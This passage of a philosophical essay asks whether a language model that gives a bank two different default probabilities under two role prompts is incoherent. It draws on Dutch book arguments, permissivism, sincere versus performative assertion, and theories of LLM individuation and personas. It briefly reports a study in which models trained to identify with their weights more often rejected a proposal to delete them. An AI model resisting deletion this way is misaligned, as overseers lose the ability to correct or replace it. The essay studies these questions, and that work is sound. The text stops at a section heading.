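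By this standard, the bank's two roles should agree, at least on matters that affect the same money, while two roles at rival banks need not. It is less clear whether the roles can coordinate, because two separate sessions cannot communicate directly, but the bank could pass one session's answer to the other. Easwaran and Stern notice a similar ambiguity in the case of a drinker who can't remember what he learned the night before. The person as a whole could have done better by drinking less, though his morning self could not have. In the bank's case, it seems right to consider what the whole bank could have done, since the bank kept the sessions apart.

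Other defenders of group Dutch books have narrowed their claims. Donald Gillies extended the argument from individuals to social groups. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, repairs Gillies's argument but finds that the resulting norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended. Rowbottom's own account, in *Group level interpretations of probability*, treats a group's degree of belief as a betting rate that its members have agreed on, which need not match what any of them privately believes. For example, Christensen and his wife could agree on 40% for joint bets while still disagreeing about the weather.

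### Does agreeing pay?

A Dutch book is only one sequence of decisions, and disagreement might be beneficial in others. In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew (2022) makes this objection to the usual argument and offers a replacement that averages the payoff of a credence over all the decisions its holder might face.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a role receives an offer of one default ticket at a random price t, with all prices between 0 and 1 equally likely, and buys whenever t is below its probability p. Its average profit is

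if the borrower defaults: ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = 1/2 − (1 − p)²/2

if it does not: ∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2

In both cases, the profit is a constant minus half the squared gap between p and the outcome, so a role with a better Brier score also earns more on average. With answers of 0.30 and 0.45, the two roles' squared gaps add up to 0.7925 if the borrower defaults and 0.2925 if it doesn't. If both had answered 0.375, the totals would have been lower, at 0.78125 and 0.28125. Pettigrew shows more generally that, under natural assumptions about which decisions are likely to come up, for any group that disagrees there is a single set of credences that would have given the group a better total, whatever happened, if every member had held it.

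The result matters only to someone who cares about the total. If the borrower defaults, the risk officer does worse for having moved from 0.45 to 0.375, and only the forecaster's improvement makes up for it. A bank that has both roles can accept this tradeoff, but two rival banks with one role each have no reason to.

Agreeing on an arbitrary number isn't guaranteed to help either. In this example, a shared answer beats the original pair in both outcomes only if it lies between about 0.371 and 0.382. If the bank replaced the risk officer's answer with the forecaster's 0.30, the squared gaps would add up to 0.98 on a default, compared with 0.7925 for the original pair, so the bank would need some reason to think the forecaster was right.

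The guarantee is also no evidence that 0.375 is true. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, considers two diners who add up the same bill and get different totals. Splitting the difference would be correct only if both had made mistakes that exactly cancel, which is very unlikely. Miller compares such cases to a computer science problem in which a faulty component sends different values to different parts of a system, and the other parts have no way to identify the correct value. Two parties who disagree have no majority, so they need an outside check that both trust. Likewise, the bank cannot tell from 0.30 and 0.45 alone which number to correct. However, Miller's faults are arbitrary, like skipping a line of the bill, whereas a role instruction may push answers in the same direction every time.

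Miller uses the comparison to argue against Christensen that the same uncorrected fault is present when two people disagree, when one person's credences differ at two times, and when one person's credences are incoherent at a single time. Miller therefore sees no principled reason to count only the last case against an ideally rational agent. That ideal is not meant as a standard for human beings, though, and it would be hard to apply to the bank's model without saying which of its answers belong together.

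### Two people, or one person with two answers?

Two people who disagree have usually had different experiences, and some of their disagreement comes from experience that neither could fully convey to the other. The forecaster and the risk officer run on the same weights and are given the same file, and they differ only in their instructions.

This resembles a fault that Frank Ramsey described in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a person's degrees of belief are incoherent, whether they accept an offer can depend on how it is presented, which Ramsey thought absurd. The philosopher Brad Armendt uses the term "divided-mind" inconsistency for cases where an agent gives conflicting evaluations to the same option. Not all incoherence involves such a conflict. For example, someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard of its proof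 need not have two opinions about anything. The bank's case fits Armendt's description because the model put two different prices on identical tickets.

But people also speak in different capacities. One of Easwaran and Stern's examples is a lawyer who has to argue at different times that different people committed the same murder. These arguments conflict, but the lawyer doesn't offer them as a single view of who did it. Even sincere beliefs can conflict without much harm if a person uses them for separate purposes. Easwaran and Stern recall David Lewis's case of a man who believes that the main street of his town runs east to west, that the railway runs north to south, and that the two are roughly parallel. He uses one belief to walk around town and another to catch trains, so the contradiction rarely matters, though it would if he had to walk to the next town along the tracks.

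Easwaran and Stern think the demand for coherence comes from what credences are used for, so they don't need to decide first whether two sets of credences belong to one agent. The bank can therefore ask what its two numbers are for without first settling whether the agent is the model, the conversation or the role. If both numbers estimate the same borrower's chance of default, on the same evidence, and guide what the same bank does with its money, the model looks much more like one person with two answers. The other possibilities are that the roles had different evidence, that the evidence allowed both numbers, or that at least one number was not meant as an estimate.

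### Did the roles have the same evidence?

Different evidence is the easiest excuse to accept. Suppose that 42% of borrowers who go on to default miss a payment first, compared with 22% of those who don't default. If only the risk officer's file mentions a missed payment, then by Bayes' rule its probability should be

0.30 × 0.42 / (0.30 × 0.42 + 0.70 × 0.22) = 0.45

In that case, both roles have answered correctly. The bettor can still make 0.15 from the bank, but the remedy is to tell the forecaster about the missed payment rather than average the two probabilities.

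A role instruction can contain evidence. "You are the risk officer of a bank that has just lost its largest depositor" gives the model information about the economy, and "you are an economist in 1913" means it should leave out everything learned since then. A bare job title is harder to count as evidence, because typing "risk officer" into a prompt doesn't make the bank's borrower more likely to default. Risk officers may well appear more often in a model's training text when loans are in trouble, so the model could reasonably predict more defaults in documents where one is speaking. But in a prompt, the job title is the asker's free choice, like the language of a question in Dragonevskiy's tests, at least where the deployer has declared that both roles are estimating the same thing.

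Different evidence can also make a well-organised team look easier to exploit than it is. In *Bets on hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) consider a group whose members have the same initial probabilities and goals, but see different things and decide separately. Three colleagues are each given a black or white hat by coin toss, and each sees only the other two hats. Before looking, each gives a probability of 0.75 that the hats are not all the same colour. At least one of them will then see two matching hats and lower that probability to 0.50. A bookmaker could apparently sell the group a bet on mixed colours at 0.75, then buy it back at 0.50 from someone whose probability has fallen.

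Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that this Dutch book is flawed because it treats a credence as a betting price and ignores strategy. If all the hats match, all three colleagues would offer to sell, and each has a one-in-three chance of being the seller. If they don't all match, only one colleague would offer, and the bookmaker has to deal with that person. A colleague who offers is therefore three times as likely to be the seller if the hats differ, which raises the right price back to 0.75. This price differs from the seller's credence of 0.50, though nobody is irrational. A bank that infers its roles' probabilities from their bets could make the same mistake as the bookmaker.

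### Can the same evidence support both numbers?

Suppose both roles see the same file, which shows that 30 of 100 similar borrowers over the past decade defaulted, including 9 of the 20 who borrowed in years like this one. The forecaster relies on the larger sample and says 0.30, while the risk officer relies on the closer match and says 0.45. Neither has made an obvious mistake.

Both of the bank's answers could be rational if permissivism is true, meaning that one body of evidence can allow more than one rational credence. Opponents of permissivism defend uniqueness, the view that the evidence always allows exactly one. On that view, at least one of the two answers is irrational, even if nobody can say which.

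Roger White argued against permissivism in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). If the evidence in a criminal case permits believing either that the defendant is guilty or that he isn't, an inquirer could skip the evidence and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. She would end up with a belief that the evidence permits, just as she would after careful study, so it is unclear what studying the evidence would add. White finds this absurd and concludes that evidence cannot permit both beliefs. Permissivists usually answer that the choice isn't arbitrary for the person who makes it. She has her own standards for weighing evidence, such as how much she trusts small samples that closely match the case, and she thinks those standards, which a pill would ignore, are more likely than others to lead her to the truth.

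This answer works less well for roles. A person's standards are fairly stable, and she can't swap them to get the conclusion she wants. But a loan manager can ask the forecaster if she wants to approve the loan, or the risk officer if she wants to reject it. Choosing a role is then like taking White's pill, except that the manager knows in advance which belief it will produce. It would help if the bank had chosen each role's standards beforehand and for a reason, such as that recent samples had predicted defaults better in loans of this type.

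Permissivism also doesn't imply that one agent may hold several permitted credences at once. In another version of the rover example, one friend gives the launch a 40% chance and the landing 30%, and a second gives them 90% and 60%. A third friend takes the first friend's 40% for the launch and the second's 60% for the landing. Each number comes from someone rational, but he now thinks the landing is more likely than the launch it requires. Easwaran and Stern point out that he is wrong whether or not evidence is permissive. Similarly, the evidence might permit the bank's model to give either 0.30 or 0.45, but permissivism makes it acceptable to give both only if the two roles already count as separate thinkers.

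### Was the answer a sincere one?

If a user asks a model to play Napoleon on the morning of Waterloo and the model gives a 90% chance of victory, that estimate is part of the performance the user asked for, not a bad forecast. If the model gives a different probability in a forecaster role, it hasn't contradicted itself, just as a novelist doesn't when two characters disagree.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, relies on this distinction. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, but not to performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, and so is a role the user has asked Claude to play.

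In the bank's case, the important condition is that both sides know the answer is a performance. If a loan manager who can't see the system prompt asks an internal tool how likely the borrower is to default and reads "0.45", she has no reason to think the answer is a performance. Under the constitution, companies that build on Claude may give it a persona with another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", but may not use the persona to give users false information that could deceive them. Claude is also supposed to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. If the model has a single degree of confidence that the borrower will default, as the manager would naturally assume, it cannot meet that standard while sincerely answering 0.30 in one role and 0.45 in another on the same evidence.

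Answers given within a framework that is obvious from the context fall in between. Anthropic does not count them as deceptive, and its example is explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. "Under the bank's stress assumptions, the probability is 0.45" is such an answer, because the reader can see the assumptions and ask for an estimate without them. A bare 0.45 from the same role doesn't qualify because it hides those assumptions. This is what Anthropic wants from Claude, and a model may fall short of it. But when two roles conflict, a deployer can still ask whether the people reading the answers would take both as sincere.

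### Planning on a number without believing it

A sincere speaker can also use a claim without believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. Acceptance is voluntary in a way that belief isn't. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept for professional purposes that a client is innocent, and reason from that premise, while privately believing the client is guilty.

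Michael Bratman's "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992) has an example closer to the bank's. Someone planning a construction project has a range of estimates for what it will cost. Running out of money halfway would be a disaster, so in his planning he takes for granted that the cost will be at the top of the range. But if a friend offered a prize for the closest guess, he would guess lower. Bratman concludes that what a person reasonably accepts can vary with the context, but what he reasonably believes at a given time normally does not.

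If the risk officer's 0.45 is like the builder's cost figure, it does not conflict with the forecaster's 0.30, because the bank can plan on 0.45 while believing 0.30. To check, one can ask the risk officer how likely the default is, leaving the planning rules aside. If it answers 0.30, the roles probably already agreed about the facts. If it still answers 0.45, acceptance does not explain the difference. The check is imperfect because the question might lead the model to drop the risk officer role and answer as its default persona, whose estimate may differ.

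Easwaran and Stern instead see stable belief, brief belief and mere supposition as a continuum, and would count a credence that someone adopts to get through a joint task as a temporary belief. But they also think that a person who temporarily departs from her usual credences may have to tell others so if they ask. In practice, on either view, the risk officer should label its number. Otherwise, the next reader may mistake a planning figure for an estimate and add another safety margin.

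### Caution belongs in the costs

Much of what people want from a cautious role does not require a different probability. Suppose both roles put the chance of default at 0.30 and each has to decide whether to flag the loan. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of missing a default. Not flagging has an expected cost of pb, and flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)a. The cheaper choice is therefore to flag the loan whenever

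p > a / (a + b)

The risk officer treats a missed default as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it flags any loan whose probability of default is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. The forecaster has to say whether a default is more likely than not and treats both mistakes as equally bad, so its threshold is 0.50. If both estimate the probability at 0.30, the risk officer flags the loan and the forecaster doesn't. They agree on the probability, and both decisions are right given how each role weighs the two mistakes.

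If the risk officer also raises its probability to be on the safe side, it counts the same caution twice. Suppose it multiplies every estimate by 1.5, which turns 0.30 into 0.45. A borrower with a 0.15 chance of default then gets 0.225, which is above the threshold of 0.20. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed default costs 4, flagging this loan has an expected cost of 0.85, against 0.60 for leaving it alone. Colleagues whose costs are different can also make mistakes if they rely on the inflated estimates. One who uses the 0.45 to set an interest rate would charge for an expected loss of 45 on a loan of 100 instead of 30.

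However, a role can legitimately build caution into its prices. If the risk officer would sell protection at 0.45 but wouldn't buy it at that price, the bettor can't sell the officer a ticket for 0.45, and the Dutch book at the beginning fails. Dragonevskiy restates a result by Peter Walley that covers this case: an agent that quotes separate buying and selling prices avoids a sure loss as long as some coherent set of probabilities fits between them. An insurer that thinks an event is 30% likely can sell cover at 0.45 without contradicting itself.

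Andrews describes a way to look for probabilities and utilities in a model's choices. The model divides a budget among claims that each pay out in one possible outcome, and the prices of the claims change from question to question. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one utility function, which measures how much extra money is worth to the agent, can explain all the choices. A tester could extend this by giving both roles the same problems and checking whether one set of probabilities, with a separate utility function for each role, explains all their choices. If it does, the choices give no reason to think that the roles disagree about the facts.

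The utility function in that theorem depends only on how much money the agent has, not on which outcome produced it. This may not suit a risk officer, since a bank probably needs money more after a large default. If each unit were worth about 1.9 times as much to the bank after a default, a risk officer with a credence of 0.30 would pay up to 0.45 for a default ticket. The missed payment in the earlier example raised the price to the same 0.45, because it was about 1.9 times as likely for a borrower who would default as for one who would not. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether the risk officer had bad news or a greater need for the money. Even if two departments agree on the probability, the bank loses 0.15 when one pays 0.45 for a ticket that the other sells for 0.30.

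## Which entity should have to be consistent: the model, the conversation or the role?

The bank loses money when its two roles give different estimates, so it has a reason to make them agree whether or not the roles belong to one agent. But anyone who calls the model irrational for answering both 0.30 and 0.45 has to show that a single thinker gave both answers. Philosophers call this the individuation problem, the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin point out that even people who regard a model's mind as a useful fiction still have to decide which answers the fiction covers.

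In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether language models really have beliefs. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had the belief. Chalmers grants quasi-beliefs even to a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment, in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). Two quasi-beliefs can still conflict, so we can ask whether a system's quasi-beliefs are consistent. To identify what has them, Chalmers looks for a single system that actually processes the user's messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent quasi-beliefs that match the ones it appears to have.

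### From the model to the conversation

The obvious candidate is the model, meaning the function fixed by its architecture and weights. Both of the bank's answers come from the same weights, which also hold whatever the model learned about loans in training. If one believer is behind every role, it seems natural to identify it with the model. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes a related idea, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the shoggoth hypothesis, that one lasting conscious subject is behind all the characters a model plays. But that hypothesis is about consciousness, and such a subject might have no opinion about loans.

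Chalmers gives three reasons to reject the model as the thing a user talks to. The model is an abstract object that might never run on any computer. It stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas the thing a user talks to seems to learn. And its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any one set of beliefs. Requiring the model to be consistent would also be very demanding, because any two sincere answers it gave on the same evidence would have to agree, even if it gave them to rival banks.

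A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model over some period. Unlike the abstract model, it exists in the world and does the computing. But conversations move between servers and share them, so if the physical instance had to be consistent, two answers would have to agree only if they came from the same machine. Whether the bank's model had contradicted itself would then depend on the traffic in a data centre.

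A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart. Many machines around the world implement the cart, and no single machine is the cart, but a shopper can still put things in it.

Birch objects that successive steps of a conversation share only the transcript and the weights, which he thinks is too little to sustain a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between the steps. When a model processes a token, it stores a value, which holds information, and a key, which marks what kind of information that is. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find the relevant values. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

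Some of those numbers can represent a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of its line, when the transcript did not yet mention a rabbit, and then steered the line toward that ending.

These links hold only within a conversation. If the bank runs its forecaster and risk officer in separate conversations, they are two virtual instances, so their estimates need not agree. If a loan manager asks for both estimates in one conversation, they come from the same virtual instance and should agree.

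Many chat services complicate this by switching models partway through a conversation, for instance when a hard question goes to a slower reasoning model. The virtual instance ends at the switch. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances that each receive the conversation so far from the previous one. This fits the user's experience of talking to one partner throughout. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it computes its own from the transcript. If the switch came after "His hunger", the plan to end on "rabbit" might disappear and the line might end on "habit". They think such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

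Congdon suspects that even the thread is too large a unit. He expects that software could alternate between two models token by token and still produce sensible text, and he suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the scale of single tokens. A coherence test would then rarely apply, because it compares probabilities and one token rarely contains more than one.

### When the persona changes

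A virtual instance or a thread can also change character midway. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that fits a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They hypothesise that a model's internal states tend to settle into a few distinct regions, each corresponding to a persona, though there is still little evidence that the regions have sharp boundaries. The best-supported persona is the helpful assistant. Another is the "evil" persona that appears after narrow training on tasks like writing insecure code. A third may be "Aura", Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious characters that users report having awakened.

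In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the open model Qwen3-32B had drifted into the Aura persona. Without changing the transcript, they edited the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier replies, shifting them by about 15% along the direction that separates the assistant from other characters. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. The persona evidently persisted partly through the model's internal record of its earlier replies, since the words alone did not sustain it. They call the result preliminary.

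Beckmann and Butlin derive two further candidates from this work. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. If a conversation drifts from the assistant persona to one called Aura, one mind replaces another, and the answers before and after the change need not agree. Each mind then has reasonably coherent attitudes, which a whole conversation may lack. A difficulty is that the new mind begins with the old one's memories, because the keys and values from earlier in the conversation remain available. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. He kept his memories, and people normally regard him as the same man.

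On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a running model that produce a given persona, across every conversation where that persona appears. Suppose a user loses an account and later gets the same model to produce Aura again. The user will naturally feel that they have, to some extent, recovered the same character. The main objection is that nothing connects the two conversations, so one mind could believe a claim in one and deny it in the other. Beckmann and Butlin answer that different experiences would explain the difference, as they do when a person changes her mind over time. That answer doesn't work for the bank's two conversations, because both contain the same file.

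The persona views probably don't justify the disagreement between the bank's forecaster and its risk officer. Beckmann and Butlin treat many roles as shallow performances on top of a persona. For example, an assistant that is only playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. The forecaster and the risk officer are probably both the helpful assistant doing different jobs. If so, the model-persona view requires their estimates to agree, and the instance-persona view requires this within a single conversation.

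So none of these candidates corresponds exactly to the role. The closest is the character a model simulates. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch that such characters, which have at least apparently stable dispositions, can plausibly have minds of their own. A role that produced such a character could be a separate thinker, but the instruction "you are a risk officer" may be too brief to produce one.

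The last candidate is the deployed system, meaning the models, prompts, software and staff that do a job together, and the organisation answerable for it. The bank bears the loss when its roles disagree, and it can pass one role's answer to the other. It would bear the same loss if the two roles ran on models from different companies, a case that no view about a single model's mind would cover. One objection is that contracts and organisation charts set the system's boundaries, which can be arbitrary. The model's supplier may also serve two rival banks that have no reason to agree. By Easwaran and Stern's standard, the relevant organisation is the one whose interests the answers serve, which here is the bank.

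The table shows when each candidate would require two sincere answers on the same evidence to agree.

| Candidate | Separate conversations, same model | One conversation, new role | One conversation, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Physical instance | Only on the same hardware | Only on the same hardware | No |
| Virtual instance | No | Yes | No |
| Thread | No | Yes | Yes |
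| Instance-persona | No | If the persona stays the same | No |
| Model-persona | If the persona is the same | If the persona stays the same | No |
| Deployed system | If both answers serve the same purpose | If both answers serve the same purpose | If both answers serve the same purpose |

### Two agents, or one incoherent agent?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) that the agent is the conversation. As interpretationists, they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein says that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that fits the whole model.

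This makes it hard to show that a model is incoherent across roles. Goldstein and Lederman deny that the model is an agent because no coherent set of beliefs predicts what it does in all its conversations. But if interpreters find agents by looking for coherence, the conflict between 0.30 and 0.45 becomes evidence that the bank has two agents, each of them coherent. Wilder describes the same choice in *Do LLMs have beliefs*. A model whose personas behave in conflicting ways could be a platform for several agents or a single underlying agent with incoherent beliefs.

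If we could split a model into any number of agents, no model could fail a test of consistency. Even Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's test, would show no inconsistency if we treated each of its answers about a stock as coming from a separate agent.

Interpretationists try not to divide a system into too many agents. The beliefs they attribute have to be fairly simple and predict behaviour well, and beliefs attributed to an agent that exists for only one answer can't predict any further behaviour.

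The bank could apply this by asking both roles about 100 borrowers. Suppose the risk officer's probability of default is always 1.5 times the forecaster's. One set of beliefs and one rule for the risk officer's reports would then explain all 200 answers, without a second believer. Suppose instead that the risk officer rates farms riskier and shops safer than the forecaster does. If its later answers about interest rates and collateral reflect the same view, the case for a second believer is much stronger. The bank should test the split on answers it didn't use to make it. Some cases will still be unclear, because the one-believer and two-believer descriptions may predict the new answers about equally well.

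Carol Rovane avoids the circle differently. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argues that a commitment to rational unity marks an agent's boundaries. An agent tries to resolve contradictions among its beliefs, rank its preferences and act on its judgment of everything it knows. Several people who share this commitment can form one agent, and one human being can contain more than one. An agent committed to unity that falls short of it is irrational, so incoherence doesn't automatically turn it into two agents.

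To look for this commitment, the bank could show the risk officer the forecaster's 0.30 and see whether it treats the number as its own answer, to be reconciled with 0.45, or as a colleague's opinion. The result would be hard to interpret because a model may move toward any number it sees. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, a user's gut feeling of 70% disturbed a model's estimates.

Training can also change what a model identifies with. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to, using 1,200 dialogues for each definition. Before this training, the models judged an identical deployment (same weights, context, objective and preferences) to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. Models that had learned to identify with their weights did so in 70% of responses, and models that had learned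 to identify with the current running process never did. Models that identified with their weights were also 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them, although the dialogues had expressed no preferences.

Hao and Ho did not test whether a model that identifies with its weights gives more consistent probabilities across conversations. If such a model did, a developer could partly create the kind of agent Rovane describes. Hao and Ho note that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave settles what a model's "I" refers to.

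### One mind in fragments, many minds in a group

The example that Easwaran and Stern borrow comes from David Lewis, who once thought that a street and a railway in Princeton were parallel. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), he explained that his beliefs had been in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he put them together, he corrected them and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest. It would be odd to say that he had been two people before then. One person can hold conflicting beliefs, so a conflict between two roles is not enough to show that there are two agents.

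Language models do something similar when related questions arrive together, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it answered a whole batch in one query. But Lewis stayed corrected, whereas a model starts its next session with the same weights and no memory of the correction, so someone outside the session has to record the corrected answer and supply it again.

Andy Egan argues in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmentation can be useful even to a mind with unlimited processing power. Some ways of forming beliefs, perhaps including perception, work automatically and are sometimes wrong. If every new belief immediately changed all the others, one illusion could make many of them wrong. A bank might keep the model's roles separate for the same reason, so that one role's misreading of a file doesn't affect the other. This is a good reason to collect the estimates separately, but it doesn't justify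 betting on both afterwards.

A group has the opposite problem of forming one view from its members' many views. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that organisations can be agents in their own right, but that consistent members don't guarantee a consistent group. Three judges can each be consistent while one majority accepts the first premise of an argument, a different majority accepts the second, and a third majority rejects the conclusion.

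The same can happen with probabilities. Suppose the bank asks three roles how likely a borrower is to default this year, next year, and in either year, and takes the middle answer to each question.

| | This year | Next year | Either year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Risk officer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Auditor | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Middle answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
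| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Each role is coherent, since its probabilities for the two years add up to the third number. The middle answers don't add up, but the averages do, and they always will if each role is coherent. If the deployed system has to be consistent, the bank must check both the roles and how it combines their answers.

### Do the rules apply to language models at all?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the norms of rationality apply only to something with the right internal states, such as beliefs. A toaster has no such states, so on this view a toaster with conflicting settings is arational rather than irrational.

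Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to predict text has any beliefs, even if it represents the world. A belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. The function of a text predictor's internal states is to predict text, so a false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. Later training that rewards truthful answers can make truth one of the aims of these states, and some of them can then become beliefs.

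This may separate some roles from others, though Hofweber and colleagues don't draw the distinction here. If a developer rewards an assistant for truthful answers, truth plausibly plays a part in how it estimates a borrower's chance of default, whatever its job title. A model playing Napoleon succeeds if it says what Napoleon would have said. On this reasoning, the norms could apply to the forecaster and risk officer roles but not to the Napoleon role.

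Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure a model's credence without asking it for a number. They compare how likely the model is to answer yes and no when asked whether a claim A is true:

credence in A = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) covers all affirmative replies, including "sure" and "yeah", and P(no) covers all negative ones. If the model puts 0.27 on yes, 0.63 on no and 0.10 on other replies, its credence is 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30. A researcher who measured this under each of the bank's role instructions might get two different credences, but could not tell from the formula whether they belonged to one believer.

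In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models can't avoid incoherence when the questions come in separate prompts, because of how they produce text. In his example, A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its weight among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
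| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the model always gives the answer with the most weight. It gives 30% for A and 40% for B, since each of these answers has a weight of 0.4 and no other has more than 0.3. But the last two hypotheses both give 30% for "A or B", and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model gives 30% instead of 70%. If it traded tickets that pay $100 at these prices, it could buy one on A and one on B for $70, sell one on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happened. Drawing answers at random would be worse, because the model could then give two different answers to the same question.

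A person with the same uncertainty would take weighted averages and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly. Goldstein thinks the error comes from choosing the most likely text, which is a different task from estimating how likely an event is.

The argument assumes that the weights on different answers fit together in meaning, as they do in the table, and that the model is uncertain which number to write. If a single hypothesis had more than half the weight, the most likely answers would all come from it and would be coherent. Goldstein expects the uncertainty to remain, because training text contains many different claims about likelihood and training discourages extreme predictions. That seems less convincing for current models that reason before they answer. Once a model has written out a calculation ending in 21%, it will almost certainly answer 21%, although separate runs may still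 reason differently.

Even if no model can be perfectly coherent, some can come close. The models that Andrews and Sarkar tested differ greatly in coherence, although they all generate text token by token, so something other than next-token prediction must explain most of the differences.

Goldstein accepts that his argument doesn't rule out coherence within one conversation, where the model can see its previous answers. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, whose coherence his argument challenges, from the agent of the context, which might be coherent. The bank's deployed system could also be coherent, even if the model's individual answers were not, by averaging many answers to each question. If the bank drew these answers at random according to the weights in the table, the averages would approach 21%, 25% and 46%.

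Goldstein also thinks his argument counts against the underlying model having beliefs. He says people's lapses look like noise or specific biases on top of a general tendency to act sensibly, whereas token probabilities explain a model's answers without any such tendency. A critic could reply that neurons explain people's answers too, and people still have beliefs.

### A norm or a specification?

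Much of this dispute matters only if agreement between roles is a norm of rationality. Such a norm applies only to an agent with beliefs, because it is a standard for how those beliefs fit together. Agreement could instead be an engineering specification, which requires only a purpose and someone who wants it met. For example, a boiler's operator may require its two thermometers to agree to within one degree. If they don't, something needs repair, whether or not the thermometers belong to a single agent. A system that meets such a specification needs to be rational only in the thin sense that Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, which means little more than working properly.

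The bank could require its forecaster and risk officer to give default probabilities within 0.02 of each other whenever they read the same file, unless the risk officer labels its number as a stress figure. The rule could cover models from two different companies and exclude both Napoleon and a rival bank that uses the same model. Dragonevskiy's approach, in which the deployer declares which contexts are equivalent, already works this way. The choice of purpose still matters, because a bank that exempted every awkward pair of roles would satisfy its rule and keep losing money.

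But a specification can't settle every question about consistency. The bank could meet its specification by copying the forecaster's number into the risk officer's report. That would prevent the sure loss, but it would give a researcher no evidence about whether the model has a single opinion of the borrower.

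## Does a model's internal judgment change when it takes on a role?

The bank's model may have a single judgment of the borrower that stays the same in every role, and report it as 0.30 in one role and 0.45 in another. The bank could then try to recover that judgment and use it to reconcile the forecaster's and risk officer's estimates. But if the words "you are a risk officer" change the judgment itself, any agreement would have to come from outside the model. The two estimates can't show which is the case, because either kind of model could give them. Several research groups have therefore studied what happens inside a model while it plays a role.

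### How a truth probe works

As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to tell whether the model represents a statement as true. To train one, a researcher feeds the model hundreds of statements whose truth is settled, records the activations x at the last token of each statement, and looks for weights w and a constant b that make the score

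s = w · x + b

high for true statements and low for false ones. (The product w · x multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results.) The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement lies along it.

The researcher then keeps w and b fixed and scores new statements. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. A probe with an AUC of 0 ranks every pair backwards, so reversing its scores would make it perfect.

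A high AUC shows that a classifier can distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

### Darwin and the aether

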